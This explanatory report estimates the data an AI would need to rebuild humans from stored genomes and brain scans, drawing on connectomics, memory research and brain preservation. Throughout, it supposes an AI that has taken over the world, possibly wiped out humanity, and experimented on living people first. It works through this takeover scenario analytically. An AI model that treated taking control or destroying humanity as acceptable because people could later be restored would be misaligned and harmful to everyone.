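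The DNA also needs the right *epigenetic marks*, chemical tags that help determine which genes a cell uses. Eggs and sperm carry different marks, and some genes work only from the mother's copy or only from the father's. In 1984 two research groups made mouse embryos with two sets of chromosomes from mothers or two from fathers, and the embryos failed to develop to term. Their DNA letters were normal, but they lacked the combination of egg and sperm marks that an embryo needs. The marks take little space to store. One copy of the human genome has about 28 million sites where the most common kind of mark can occur, so recording a yes or no for each site takes 3.5 megabytes (own calculation). One pattern for eggs and one for sperm might be enough for everybody. The AI would still need a way to put the marks on the DNA.

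The embryo then needs a womb, or a substitute for one, for nine months. After birth the child needs microbes. Human milk contains sugars that a baby cannot digest but that feed bacteria in its gut, so an AI that kept only human DNA would leave out part of how a human infant eats. Adding the DNA of a thousand gut species would take only about a gigabyte (own calculation), but these bacteria would need their own decoder.

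Children do not inherit a language through their genes, and the first generation grown from a genome record would have no human parents to learn one from. They might invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua invented a sign language after schools began bringing them together in the late 1970s. So children without human elders might well end up with a language and a culture, which would satisfy an AI that takes the species reading. An AI that takes the culture reading would want them to have our language and culture, and would need to store these separately and teach them to the children.

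### How much of the decoder people have built

The University of Southampton said in 2024 that nobody could yet create humans, other animals or plants from genetic information alone. Its main evidence that this might change was a bacterium made by Craig Venter's team in 2010. The team synthesised a genome of about a million letters and put it into an existing cell, which then ran on the new DNA. In January 2025 an international group finished the last of 16 synthetic chromosomes for baker's yeast, which together have about 12 million letters. A person's two genome copies are more than 500 times as long (own calculation). Later that year the Wellcome Trust funded a £10 million project to develop tools for synthesising human DNA, with a single human chromosome as a long-term goal.

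Experiments with artificial wombs have covered parts of early and late pregnancy. In 2021 Jacob Hanna's group in Israel grew mouse embryos outside the womb from day 5 to day 11 of a pregnancy that lasts about 20 days. In 2017 researchers in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive in bags of fluid for up to four weeks, starting from a stage equivalent to about 23 weeks in a human pregnancy. Those lambs had already spent most of the pregnancy inside a ewe. Neither experiment covered the long middle period, when the embryo's organs grow and a placenta keeps it alive.

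The best-known de-extinction projects relied on living cells, so they did not test whether a genome record alone is enough to bring back a species. In 2003 a team in Spain cloned the Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat that had died out three years earlier. They put nuclei from the last animal's frozen skin cells into goat eggs and used goats or goat hybrids as surrogate mothers. One kid was born, and it died within minutes because of a lung defect. The team could not have attempted this with only a file of the ibex's DNA sequence.

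In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its record of the species was DNA read from a tooth and a skull. Colossal made 20 edits to the DNA of grey wolf cells and cloned the edited cells, and dogs gave birth to the pups. The company estimates that the two species' DNA is 99.5% identical, which leaves around 12 million letters that differ (own calculation). It judged the result largely by traits such as size and coat. The pups might pass as dire wolves on that distortion measure, but on any measure that counts letters they are grey wolves with a few changes. An AI with a loose enough version of the species reading could "restore humanity" in the same way, by editing the DNA of another ape.

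An AI that had taken over the world would not be limited to what human laboratories can do, and it might find all these steps easy. A few terabytes of DNA data would then be enough for the species reading. But the AI would have little reason to risk relying on the data alone. While humans were still alive, it could freeze eggs, embryos and gut bacteria, and test whether its artificial womb worked. If it wiped out humanity before doing this research and then could not make a working egg cell, there would be no living humans to take one from.

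### The twin problem

Suppose the decoder works perfectly and the AI grows a baby from a woman's DNA. The baby is in effect the woman's identical twin, born perhaps centuries later. She will grow up to look very much like the woman, but she has none of her memories, has never met her children, and will learn whatever language the carers speak.

A person grown from a dead woman's stored genome would be someone else, like an identical twin born after her death, even if every letter of the genome were correct. Identical twins start from one fertilised egg, but when one of them dies, nobody thinks she lives on as her sister. Growing up together makes no difference, since twins separated at birth are also two people.

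A genome record also barely distinguishes between living identical twins. In 2021 researchers at deCODE genetics in Iceland found that identical twins differ on average by about five mutations from early development. An AI that had already stored one sister's genome could therefore store the other's as a pointer to the first plus five changes, which takes 26 bytes (own calculation). If the AI ignored those mutations, it could leave out the second sister's record and still rebuild the DNA of everyone on Earth. This would lose nothing on the species reading, but on the individual reading both sisters would be lost, because storing a person's DNA does not preserve the person.

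## How much data a brain record needs

To preserve both twin sisters, an AI has to store something about their brains as well as their DNA. The amount depends heavily on the level of detail. Images sharp enough to show every synapse in one brain can take more than a zettabyte. A list of which neurons connect to which takes about a petabyte, and the facts a person picks up in a lifetime might fit into a few hundred megabytes.

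### From tissue to map

A brain map has to show very small structures. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) states that a synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres across and the gap inside it is 20 to 30 nanometres wide. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres thick. Researchers therefore want images with *voxels* (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. An ordinary light microscope blurs together anything closer than about 250 nanometres.

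The established solution is to use electrons instead of light. Technicians fix the dead brain with chemicals, stain it with heavy metals so that cell membranes show up, and cut it into slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick. An electron microscope images every slice. Some machines instead image the surface of a block, shave off a thin layer and image the new surface. Both methods destroy the brain. Even a small animal's brain takes many images. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock's lab took 21 million for the fruit fly connectome.

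In a newer method, researchers embed brain tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue with it. After a 24-fold expansion, a standard light microscope can resolve features that were originally about 15 nanometres across. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) point out in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* that a whole human brain expanded that much could be over 3.5 metres long, so it would still need cutting up. Unlike electron microscopy, which cannot identify most proteins, this method lets researchers attach fluorescent labels to particular ones. In 2025 a team used expansion to trace neurons in small pieces of mouse brain about as accurately as with electron microscopy.

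The fastest electron microscope that Collins and colleagues compared would need about 330,000 years to image a human brain by itself.

After imaging, software aligns the images and works out which voxels belong to the same neuron. This is difficult because one millimetre of axon can cross 50,000 slices, and a fold or a missing slice can interrupt the tracing. The software can make *split* errors, which cut one neuron into pieces, and *merge* errors, which join two neurons. Other software finds the synapses and identifies the neuron on each side. People then proofread the result, which has been the slowest part. *Catena* (2026), which describes software that combines these steps, notes that mapping the roughly 3,000 neurons of a fruit fly larva took nearly a decade of manual work.

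Reviewers spent over 3.5 hours proofreading each neuron in the speck of human brain tissue described at the start of this report, and the original release included only 104 proofread cells. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 150 million working years (own calculation). Automation is quickly reducing the time needed. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an AI system, PATHFINDER, that reportedly raised proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. An AI able to take over the world could presumably do the proofreading itself.

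Today's finished brain maps contain many errors. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, which took about 44 person-years of proofreading. On average, about 18% of the synaptic sites the software reported were false, and it missed about 19% of the real ones. Only 40% of the connections have a proofread neuron at both ends. The map is very useful to biologists, but an AI would need a much more accurate one to make an exact copy of that fly.

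### Keeping the images

A human brain has a volume of roughly 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 1.2 zettavoxels at 10 nanometres. At two bytes per voxel, the images take 2.4 zettabytes. Collins and colleagues estimate only 206 exabytes because they assume 18-nanometre voxels and one byte each. The larger voxel size cuts the number of voxels by a factor of almost six, and using one byte instead of two halves the total.

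Three of the largest mapped brain volumes show how these estimates compare with real data. The dimensions of the mouse sample come from *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*. The image sizes for the fly and the mouse were calculated for this report, assuming one byte per voxel.

| Tissue | Volume | Neurons | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 0.08 mm³ | 166,691 | 160 terabytes |
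| Mouse visual cortex | 0.93 mm³ | about 100,000 | 1.5 petabytes |
| Human temporal cortex | 1.05 mm³ | about 16,000 | 1.4 petabytes |

Scaling the human sample up to a whole brain gives 1.6 zettabytes (own calculation), which is between the two estimates. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total digital storage in 2025 is 16 zettabytes. That would be enough to hold uncompressed 10-nanometre images of six people's brains (own calculation).

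Zanichelli and colleagues report a compression method that makes the images 128 times smaller without harming the later tracing of neurons. This would reduce the 10-nanometre images to 19 exabytes and the 18-nanometre images to 1.6 exabytes (own calculation). They estimate that one human connectome would need between 1 petabyte and 100 exabytes of storage, depending on the compression. Reducing the 10-nanometre images from 2.4 zettabytes to 1 petabyte would mean making them 2.4 million times smaller, which no image compressor comes close to. An AI could reach 1 petabyte only by extracting a map and deleting the images.

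Deleting the images is risky if the AI doesn't yet know which details it needs. Zanichelli and colleagues expect early whole-brain projects to keep enough image data to show structures inside cells, because nobody is sure what a faithful emulation requires. An AI could keep the images until it had built a working emulation, then delete whatever the emulation did not use, but it would need far more storage at the start than at the end.

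### Keeping the wiring

The simplest map is a list. For each neuron, it gives the other neurons that it sends signals to and the strength of each synapse. The size in bits is

size = S × (log₂ N + b)

where S is the number of synapses, N is the number of neurons and b is the number of bits for a synapse's strength. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so naming one takes 36.3 bits. Estimates of the number of synapses run from 10^14 to 10^15.

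The number of bits for strength comes from a team at the Salk Institute who reconstructed a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. They looked for places where one axon formed two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses had received the same signals, so any difference in size was probably noise. The differences were so small that the team could distinguish 26 sizes, and because size tracks strength, they concluded that a synapse can hold about 4.7 bits.

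Each synapse therefore takes 41 bits, or about 5 bytes, and the whole list takes 0.5 to 5 petabytes (own calculation). Nowinski (2024) gets similar totals in *On human nanoscale synaptome*. That list leaves out synapse strengths but gives every contact point its own identifier, so each synapse takes 9 to 14 bytes. For 86 billion neurons, the list takes 0.39 to 0.60 petabytes with 1,000 synapses per neuron, and 3.9 to 6.0 petabytes with 10,000. Adding the position and radius of every contact point brings the larger list to about 20 petabytes.

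A list of connections takes far less storage than the images it was made from, as the samples in the table show. At 41 bits each, the human sample's 150 million synapses take less than 0.8 gigabytes, about one part in 1.8 million of the 1.4 petabytes of images (own calculation). The fly map has 25.6 million connections, many of them made up of several synapses. With 17 bits to name a neuron and 5 bits for strength, each connection takes 22 bits, and the whole list fits into about 70 megabytes (own calculation).

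*New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, an article in Scientific American, reported the Salk result as a capacity of around one petabyte (a quadrillion bytes). That figure covers only the strengths of the synapses, not the wiring list. At 4.7 bits per synapse, a petabyte would require 1.7 × 10^15 synapses, which is above the usual range. The article mentions about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 or more connections each. At 1,000 connections per neuron, the strengths would take up only 59 terabytes (own calculation).

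### Shorter addresses

Nearly nine-tenths of the 41 bits are for the address, so shortening the address is the best way to save space. Most connections are short, and a nearby neuron does not need an address that could pick out any neuron in the brain, just as a local phone call does not need a country code.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a human-scale simulation that used brain scans to estimate that about 29% of connections in the cortex go to other regions. Suppose, then, that a neuron sends signals to 1,000 others, of which 710 are among its million nearest neurons and 290 could be anywhere. At the density in the human sample, a million neurons fill a cube of cortex about 4 millimetres across. A target inside the cube takes 20 bits to address, and a target elsewhere still takes 36. Marking which kind of address comes next takes slightly less than one more bit, so the average is about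 26 bits per connection (own calculation).

The order of the 1,000 targets doesn't matter either. Leaving it out saves log₂ 1000! bits, or 8.5 bits per target, and brings the average address down to about 17 bits. This saving was negligible for the earlier thousand-trait records, where each entry was 1,000 bits long, but it matters here because the entries are short. Including strengths, each synapse now takes 22 bits instead of 41. The list for a whole brain shrinks to 0.27 petabytes for 10^14 synapses and 2.3 petabytes for 10^15. The second figure is less than ten times the first because longer lists save more per target when the order is left out (own calculation).

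The AI could save a little more space by naming each target neuron only once. Zanichelli and colleagues note that two neurons can share 60 synapses or more, so a neuron with 10,000 synapses may reach only a few thousand others.

### Beyond the wiring

A brain state also includes whatever else determines the brain's behaviour. Labelling every neuron with its cell type adds very little data. A 2023 atlas of the human brain distinguished about 3,000 types, so each label takes 12 bits, or 130 gigabytes for the whole brain (own calculation).

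Details about individual synapses take much more space, because there are at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. Expansion methods can already show about 20 proteins in the same piece of tissue. If the AI used 5 bits to store the amount of each protein at every synapse, it would add 100 bits per synapse to the original 41. The record would then take 1.8 to 18 petabytes (own calculation). Nobody knows whether an emulation would need this information. Some of it might be predictable from the size and shape of the synapse, and the 2025 expansion team trained software to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from structure alone.

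All these records describe the brain at one moment. Synapses can change within minutes, so a record is out of date almost as soon as the AI has made it. Recording the brain's activity over time would take much more space. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, cites John von Neumann's early estimate of 10^20 bits for all the nerve impulses in a lifetime. That is about 12 exabytes, thousands of times the size of the wiring list (own calculation).

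### What a person has learned

In *How Much do People Remember?*, the psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986) estimated the contents of human memory from learning experiments rather than by counting synapses. As Merkle describes the method, people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later, they took true/false or multiple-choice tests, in which even a vague memory helps. Many of the experiments also tested people who had not seen the material, to measure how many answers an intelligent person could guess. Landauer counted only the difference between the two groups' scores, converted it to bits and divided by the time spent learning. The result was about two bits per second for every kind of material.

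A person who learned at that rate for 16 hours a day over 70 years, and forgot nothing, would store 2.9 billion bits, or about 370 megabytes (own calculation). Merkle puts the lifetime total at somewhat over 10^9 bits (10^9 bits is 125 megabytes) and thinks this is accurate only to within a factor of ten. Some teaching materials say the same paper gives a range of 10^12 to 10^15 bits, which is at least a thousand times too high.

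People do not produce information much faster than this. A fast typist manages about ten characters a second, and Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter. Someone who typed at this speed through every waking hour for 70 years would produce less than 2 gigabytes (own calculation).

Recording the strengths of a brain's synapses takes between half a million and five million times as many bits as Landauer's estimate (own calculation). The two figures could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. The synapse figure is a capacity, which doesn't depend on how much is stored. Merkle adds that the brain is highly redundant and that not all of its synapses necessarily contribute to memory. Storing the same memory in many synapses would also let it survive the loss of a few.

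The experiments also covered only part of what a brain learns. Merkle points out that Landauer did not measure the information in learning to ride a bicycle. The experiments did not count abilities the subjects already had, such as seeing a picture or understanding a sentence.

Landauer's figure is therefore a conditional description length, the number of bits needed by a reader who already has a working human mind. A woman's memory that her neighbour's dog is called Rex takes only a few bytes to write down for someone who knows what neighbours, dogs and names are. Adding that memory to a brain emulation would mean changing the right synapses, and nobody knows how to identify them. An AI that kept only the 125 megabytes would need a very capable decoder to turn them back into a person who remembers things. The decoder would also have to get everything Landauer did not measure from somewhere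 else.

### Eight billion brains

The totals for everyone alive are as follows (own calculations, using the figures above):

| What the AI keeps | Per person | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Images at 10 nanometres | 2.4 zettabytes | 20 million yottabytes |
| Images at 18 nanometres | 206 exabytes | 1.7 million yottabytes |
| Images at 18 nanometres, compressed 128-fold | 1.6 exabytes | 13,000 yottabytes |
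| Wiring, strengths and 20 proteins per synapse | 1.8 to 18 petabytes | 15 to 150 yottabytes |
| Wiring and strengths | 0.5 to 5 petabytes | 4 to 43 yottabytes |
| Wiring and strengths, with shorter addresses | 0.27 to 2.3 petabytes | 2.3 to 19 yottabytes |
| What a person has learned, at 10^9 bits | 125 megabytes | 1 exabyte |

At one petabyte per person, records of 8.3 billion people would take 8.3 yottabytes, so the LessWrong commenter's "few yotta bytes" is about right for a wiring list. The estimate fits best if the brain has close to 10^14 synapses. It holds only if the AI traces every neuron and then deletes the images. Even at 18-nanometre resolution and after 128-fold compression, the images would take several thousand times as much space as the wiring list.

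The contents of everyone's memory today would take one exabyte on Landauer's estimate, less than a tenth of the space needed to write out everyone's DNA in full. Michael Lesk compared human memory with the world's other information in 1997. History of Information's *Michael Lesk Asks, "How Much Information is There?"* quotes his estimate that the world held a few thousand petabytes (a few exabytes) in all, somewhat more than today's memories would take.

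### A shared model of the typical brain

The AI needed far less space for genomes once it stored only the differences between people. It might do the same with brains by keeping one detailed model of a typical brain and recording how each person differs from it.

In very small animals this would probably work well. The first worm connectome combined images from several worms, which was possible because worms of the same species have nearly the same 300 or so neurons. Flies are also very alike. Berg and colleagues sorted the male fly's neurons into 11,691 types and found a matching type in earlier fly maps for 97.5% of the neurons. But they say that cell types, rather than individual neurons, stay the same from one brain to another, and most types contain several neurons. When Philipp Schlegel and colleagues compared maps of two fly brains in 2024, they found that the strong connections were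 mostly the same but the number of synapses in a connection varied a surprising amount.

Human brains are likely to differ much more than this. Even the shortest wiring list above is about 170,000 times as large as a person's uncompressed genome (own calculation), so genes cannot specify each connection. They set rules for how neurons grow, and chance and experience determine the rest of the wiring, so even identical twins end up with different connections. There is also no obvious way to match each of the billions of cortical neurons in one person's brain to a neuron in someone else's. A shared model could record which types of nearby neurons a certain type usually connects to, but not the exact targets.

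Even if a model predicted every connection correctly, the AI would still have to store the strengths. At 4.7 bits each, the strengths of 10^14 synapses take 59 terabytes, about a ninth of the original list (own calculation). To shrink the record much further, the model would also have to predict most of the strengths. If it could work out all of them from the facts a person had learned, the record might shrink to about Landauer's 125 megabytes, roughly 4 million times smaller than the original list (own calculation). The true limit could be anywhere between 125 megabytes and 59 terabytes, or higher if many connections are unpredictable.

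The amount of data needed also depends on what the AI's preference allows it to lose. Suppose that before a woman was born, chance determined which of two equally suitable neurons a growing axon in her brain reached. An exact record of her brain would have to include the outcome. But if it made no difference to anything she later thought or did, an AI might be content to leave it out and pick one of the two neurons at random when it rebuilt her. Nobody yet understands the brain well enough to know how many such details the AI could safely leave out.

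Nobody has measured how much data a shared model would save in recording human brains. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers have not quantified how much brains vary between individuals, even in mice. Measuring this in people would require detailed maps of the same regions in several brains, and the largest human sample mapped so far covers less than a millionth of one brain.

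## Whether a brain record contains the person

A brain record describes a brain at one moment. If a person's memories existed only as ongoing electrical activity, the way data in a computer's working memory lasts only while the power is on, even zettabytes of brain images would not contain them. To preserve individuals, an AI therefore needs to determine whether the brain's physical structure alone holds memories, and which parts of that structure to record.

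### Memories outlast brain activity

In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient and then stop the circulation, and the brain's electrical activity ceases for a time. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, point out that this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. They add that some avalanche survivors kept their memories after the cold had stopped their hearts. Deep anaesthesia can also stop electrical activity in most of the cortex, and patients still wake up knowing who they are. Something more lasting than electrical activity must have held their memories in the meantime.

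Short-term memory probably does depend on activity. A woman scanned in the middle of a conversation might come back without its last few minutes.

Drug experiments suggest the same thing. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) describes work in which researchers temporarily stopped animals from making new proteins. Doing this during training or shortly afterwards disrupted the memory, but doing it six or more days later had no effect on recall. By then the memory seems to have taken a stable form.

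Most neuroscientists look for memories in the synapses. In 2012 researchers tagged neurons in an animal's hippocampus and later made it recall a specific memory by stimulating those neurons with light. Other teams have since erased memories and created false ones. But learning does not always change synapses in the same way. *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1* (Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) summarises evidence that young mice form a certain fear memory by strengthening synapses, while old mice do so by attaching extra inputs to the same contact point. A decoder that could find this memory in young mice by looking only for strong synapses might therefore miss it in old mice.

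Hibernation reduces brain activity for much longer than surgery does, yet memories can survive it. In *Memory on ice*, ground squirrels that had learned a maze beat untrained squirrels on their first attempt after nine months of hibernation. *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (2026) examined synapses in mice. According to the University of Tsukuba, the mice lost more than half the synapses in the hippocampus and their neurons fired about 70% less, yet they kept their long-term memories. The team concluded that memory depends on how the relevant synapses are arranged in space rather than on how strong each one is. Mackenzie (2026), in *How memories may survive hibernation*, reports that the lost connections grew back and that key hubs had survived. In Alzheimer's disease, however, synapse loss accompanies memory loss.

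If the Tsukuba team is right, an AI might be able to leave synapse strengths out of the record. That would save only about a ninth of the space, because most of a wiring list consists of addresses. It would also be very risky, because the evidence comes from one kind of memory in mice.

### What neuroscientists and doctors expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They emailed people who had published on the physical basis of memory and people listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference. Of about 4,100 people with working addresses, 312 responded and 230 finished the survey. The three researchers are not neutral about preserving brains (Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*), but they did not say in the invitation that the survey would ask about brain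 preservation.

The best-known question was about a brain preserved with chemicals and cold under ideal conditions. Respondents estimated the probability that it would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median was 41%, but the answers peaked near 10% and 75%, so few respondents may think the odds are close to even.

"At least some" is also a weak requirement, since remembering a single maze would meet it. Respondents also answered a harder question, about whether scientists could in theory use a detailed map of one animal's brain, plus recordings of brain activity from other members of its species, to build an emulation that "accurately reproduces the long-term memory behavior of the original brain". The median answer was 40%. It rose to 62% when the scientists would also have recordings from the same animal's brain cells.

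Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths. Only 45.6% agreed that a snapshot of the whole brain, including its molecules, would in principle be enough to read out one specific memory, and 32.1% disagreed. Many thought reading it out would also require recordings of brain activity (46.5%) or information about the animal's experiences and mental states (43%).

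An AI trying to restore a person may not need to read her memories. If an emulation of her brain worked, she would remember that her neighbour's dog is called Rex even if nobody could say which synapses held the name.

The same three researchers surveyed 334 American doctors in October 2025 (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026, *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*). They described an elderly patient preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest, with scans and biopsies showing an intact brain down to the synapses and key molecules. They asked how probable it was that a "significant amount" of the information "required for long-term memory and personality" was still there, so that reviving the patient "may be technologically possible" one day, however remote. The median answer was 25.5%. They also asked a simpler question, how plausible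 it was that preservation "could potentially allow for some form of revival", and 27.9% answered somewhat or very plausible, while 47% answered somewhat or very implausible.

Both figures measure opinions about something nobody has tried. The doctors' question combined the survival of information with the possibility of revival, while the neuroscientists' main question was only about information, so the doctors' lower figure does not necessarily mean that they have more doubts about memory.

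### Nobody has read a memory from a preserved brain

The Aspirational Neuroscience prize offers $100,000 to the first group that decodes a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of an animal's synapses. A team might win by using images of a dead mouse's brain to work out which sound the mouse had learned to fear. The Brain Preservation Foundation acknowledged in the prize's founding document (2019) that the evidence was "nowhere near sufficient" to prove that memory can be read from structure. It also cited a possible exception, a 2014 experiment in which single cells in the cerebellum seemed to learn the timing of a response through some mechanism inside the cell. A list of which neurons connect to which would miss such a memory.

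No one has yet won the grand prize. Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the newsletter of a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, reports that four papers won $25,000 progress awards in November 2025. The organisers hope for a full demonstration within a few years. At the award event, researchers were still debating what should count as non-trivial, and whether reading a memory requires first reconstructing the circuit the brain uses to read it.

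### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. If wiring were enough to predict how a brain behaves, that should be easiest to show in this worm.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to purple light and glow when active. In 113 worms, they stimulated neurons one at a time and watched which others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and 1,310 of them (6%) met a strict standard for a reliable response.

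The team compared these measurements with a simulation built from the wiring diagram. Pairs that the simulation linked strongly tended to respond more, but overall its predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair. The researchers then adjusted the strength of each wired connection, and whether it excited or inhibited, to fit the data as well as possible, but the match, though better, was still poor.

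Part of the explanation is that worm neurons also communicate outside the connections in the wiring diagram. They release *neuropeptides*, small chains of amino acids that drift through the tissue and act on any neuron with the right receptor. In mutant worms that lacked much of this signalling, the wiring diagram made better predictions, though still not good ones. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* has since presented a draft map of this signalling, based on which neurons make each peptide and which have receptors for it. So a dead worm still contains at least some of what the wiring diagram omits, but a scanner has to record molecules to find it.

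Even a perfect static map would not have predicted every response, because the same pair of neurons often behaved differently from one trial to the next. At the end of 2025, the Carboncopies Foundation concluded that there is "no validated working model of any brain", even one with a few hundred neurons.

### The fly

Models of the fly have done better, at least on some tests. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a fly's brain from its wiring, treating every neuron as the same simple unit. They tuned only one number, the strength per synapse, so that sugar would trigger the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of its predictions.

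In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used the same settings for a map of 172,433 neurons in a female fly's brain and nerve cord, and connected it to a simulated body. They released 20 simulated flies in arenas with 32 odour sources behind walls, and the flies reached 95% of the sources. The flies reached 18% when the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which, while keeping each neuron's number of connections and whether those connections were excitatory or inhibitory. This suggests that an AI would need to store which neurons connect to which, not only how many connections each neuron has.

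The 95% figure overstates what the wiring did by itself. A hand-written rule compared the smell on the fly's left and right and turned the body accordingly. In steering, the network mainly determined whether the smell attracted the fly, and how strongly.

Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, and seven behaved as expected. Some of the others failed because the simulation lacked something a living fly has. One large neuron triggers the fly's escape jump, but in the simulation it could not activate the motor neuron for the jump. In a living fly, the two cells are also in direct electrical contact through gap junctions, which the map does not show. The pathway worked once the researchers added this contact by hand. Some steering neurons failed because they work by reducing activity in the legs, and the simulated legs had no background activity to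 reduce.

The model was less accurate for smell. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the cells that store smell memories. In the simulation, any odour activated 68% of them, and two different odours produced almost the same pattern. The simulated flies could learn to avoid an odour paired with punishment, but they also came to avoid it after punishment alone, so their avoidance didn't show that they had learned which smell was dangerous. Both problems largely went away when the researchers reduced the output of one class of synapse to 15% of the value they had read from the map.

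*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) went further with memory. Its simulated fly learned an odour, then a second one at 85.5% of the strength an untrained brain would reach. In a separate test, it unlearned and relearned an odour in all four cycles. But the researcher created these memories inside the simulation. Nobody has trained a living fly to avoid an odour, scanned its brain and found that the resulting model avoids it too. The fly models show that a real wiring diagram can support learning, but not that it contains what a particular fly learned.

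The fly models also reproduce behaviour that almost any fly would show. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that the 2024 feeding model captured instinct, not individual memory. An AI could recreate a generic fly from stored DNA, so it would need a brain record only for what makes one fly, or one person, different from another.

*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with models that researchers adjust until they work. In the fly memory circuits it examined, this tuning tended to select the settings under which real wiring beats shuffled wiring. Brain recordings suggested that the living circuit operates under different settings, where the model with real wiring fails. This objection applies less to Minnick and colleagues' navigation test, which used the published settings unchanged.

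### What a wiring map leaves out

A brain's wiring does not determine its activity by itself. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) notes that networks with identical wiring can behave differently if their cells have different properties. The table lists the main things a wiring map may leave out. The effects of these omissions on a rebuilt person are informed guesses, because nobody has rebuilt one.

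| Missing from the map | Possible effect on the person rebuilt |
|---|---|
| Transmitters and receptors, which determine whether a signal excites or inhibits | Runaway activity like a seizure, or senses that cannot tell things apart |
| Gap junctions | Failed reflexes, and groups of neurons that no longer fire in step |
| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides | Disturbed sleep, mood, appetite and motivation |
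| Gene expression and ion channels | Neurons that fire too easily or too rarely, and loss of any memories stored inside cells |
| Glia (the brain's support cells) and the insulation they put around axons | Signals that arrive at the wrong time, and clumsy speech or movement |
| The body | No hunger, heartbeat or hormones, and skills that do not fit the new limbs |

Narcolepsy gives some idea of how serious these effects could be. People with its most common form have lost most of the neurons that make a neuropeptide called orexin. They fall asleep during the day, and strong emotion can make their muscles go limp. An emulation with perfect wiring but no neuropeptides would have no orexin at all, and would also lack many similar signals. It might keep all the woman's memories of her children but feel no urge to call them.

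Some omissions can be fixed in the decoder instead of in each person's record. If all neurons of one type respond to orexin in the same way, the AI can measure the response once and build it into the decoder. It needs to store a property separately for each person only if the property depends on that person's life or genes and cannot be worked out from the rest of the record. The neuroscientists seem to think some properties meet both conditions, since their median answer rose from 40% to 62% when the recordings came from the same brain instead of from other animals.

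An AI that relied on electron microscope images would have to infer receptors and ion channels from the shapes of cells, whereas expansion microscopy could record some of them directly. Storing the extra data may be feasible, since the activity of 20,000 genes in every neuron, at 5 bits per gene, would take about 1.1 petabytes per person (own calculation). Knowing which molecules to look for is harder.

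The body is a partial exception, because an AI with a record of the woman's genome could grow or simulate a body much like hers. That body would still lack the effects of her life, such as a stiff knee she had adjusted her walk to. A scan of only her brain would also miss the neurons in her spinal cord.

An AI in control of the world could settle many of these questions by experiment. It could record a living person's brain activity, ask what they remembered, scan the brain and see whether an emulation made from the scan gave the same answers. It would have to do this while there were still living people to compare with the emulations.

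### Keeping the brain itself

An AI that does not know which details matter could put off the decision by preserving brains without scanning them. People have already preserved several hundred patients worldwide this way in the hope of future revival, but nobody has revived any of them.

One method, the *aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation* in the neuroscientists' survey, starts with *fixation*. Technicians pump a chemical called an aldehyde through the blood vessels, and it links proteins together so that they stay in place and stop decaying. They then add antifreeze chemicals and store the brain at a very low temperature. Aurelia Song and Greg Fahy won a prize in 2018 for preserving a large mammal's brain this way. *The Brain Preservation Foundation*, a profile of the organisation that awarded the prize, quotes the organisation's announcement that the brain's connectome could last for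 centuries in storage.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues say that the method keeps the connectome and the shapes and positions of glia. They expect it also to keep proteins, fats, sugars, DNA and RNA roughly where they were. It stops all electrical activity and removes the differences in charge and chemical concentration across cell membranes. Most of the items in the table above are therefore less of a concern for a fixed brain than for a wiring map. But the linked proteins no longer work, so with any known technology the only way to get the person back would be to scan the brain and run an emulation.

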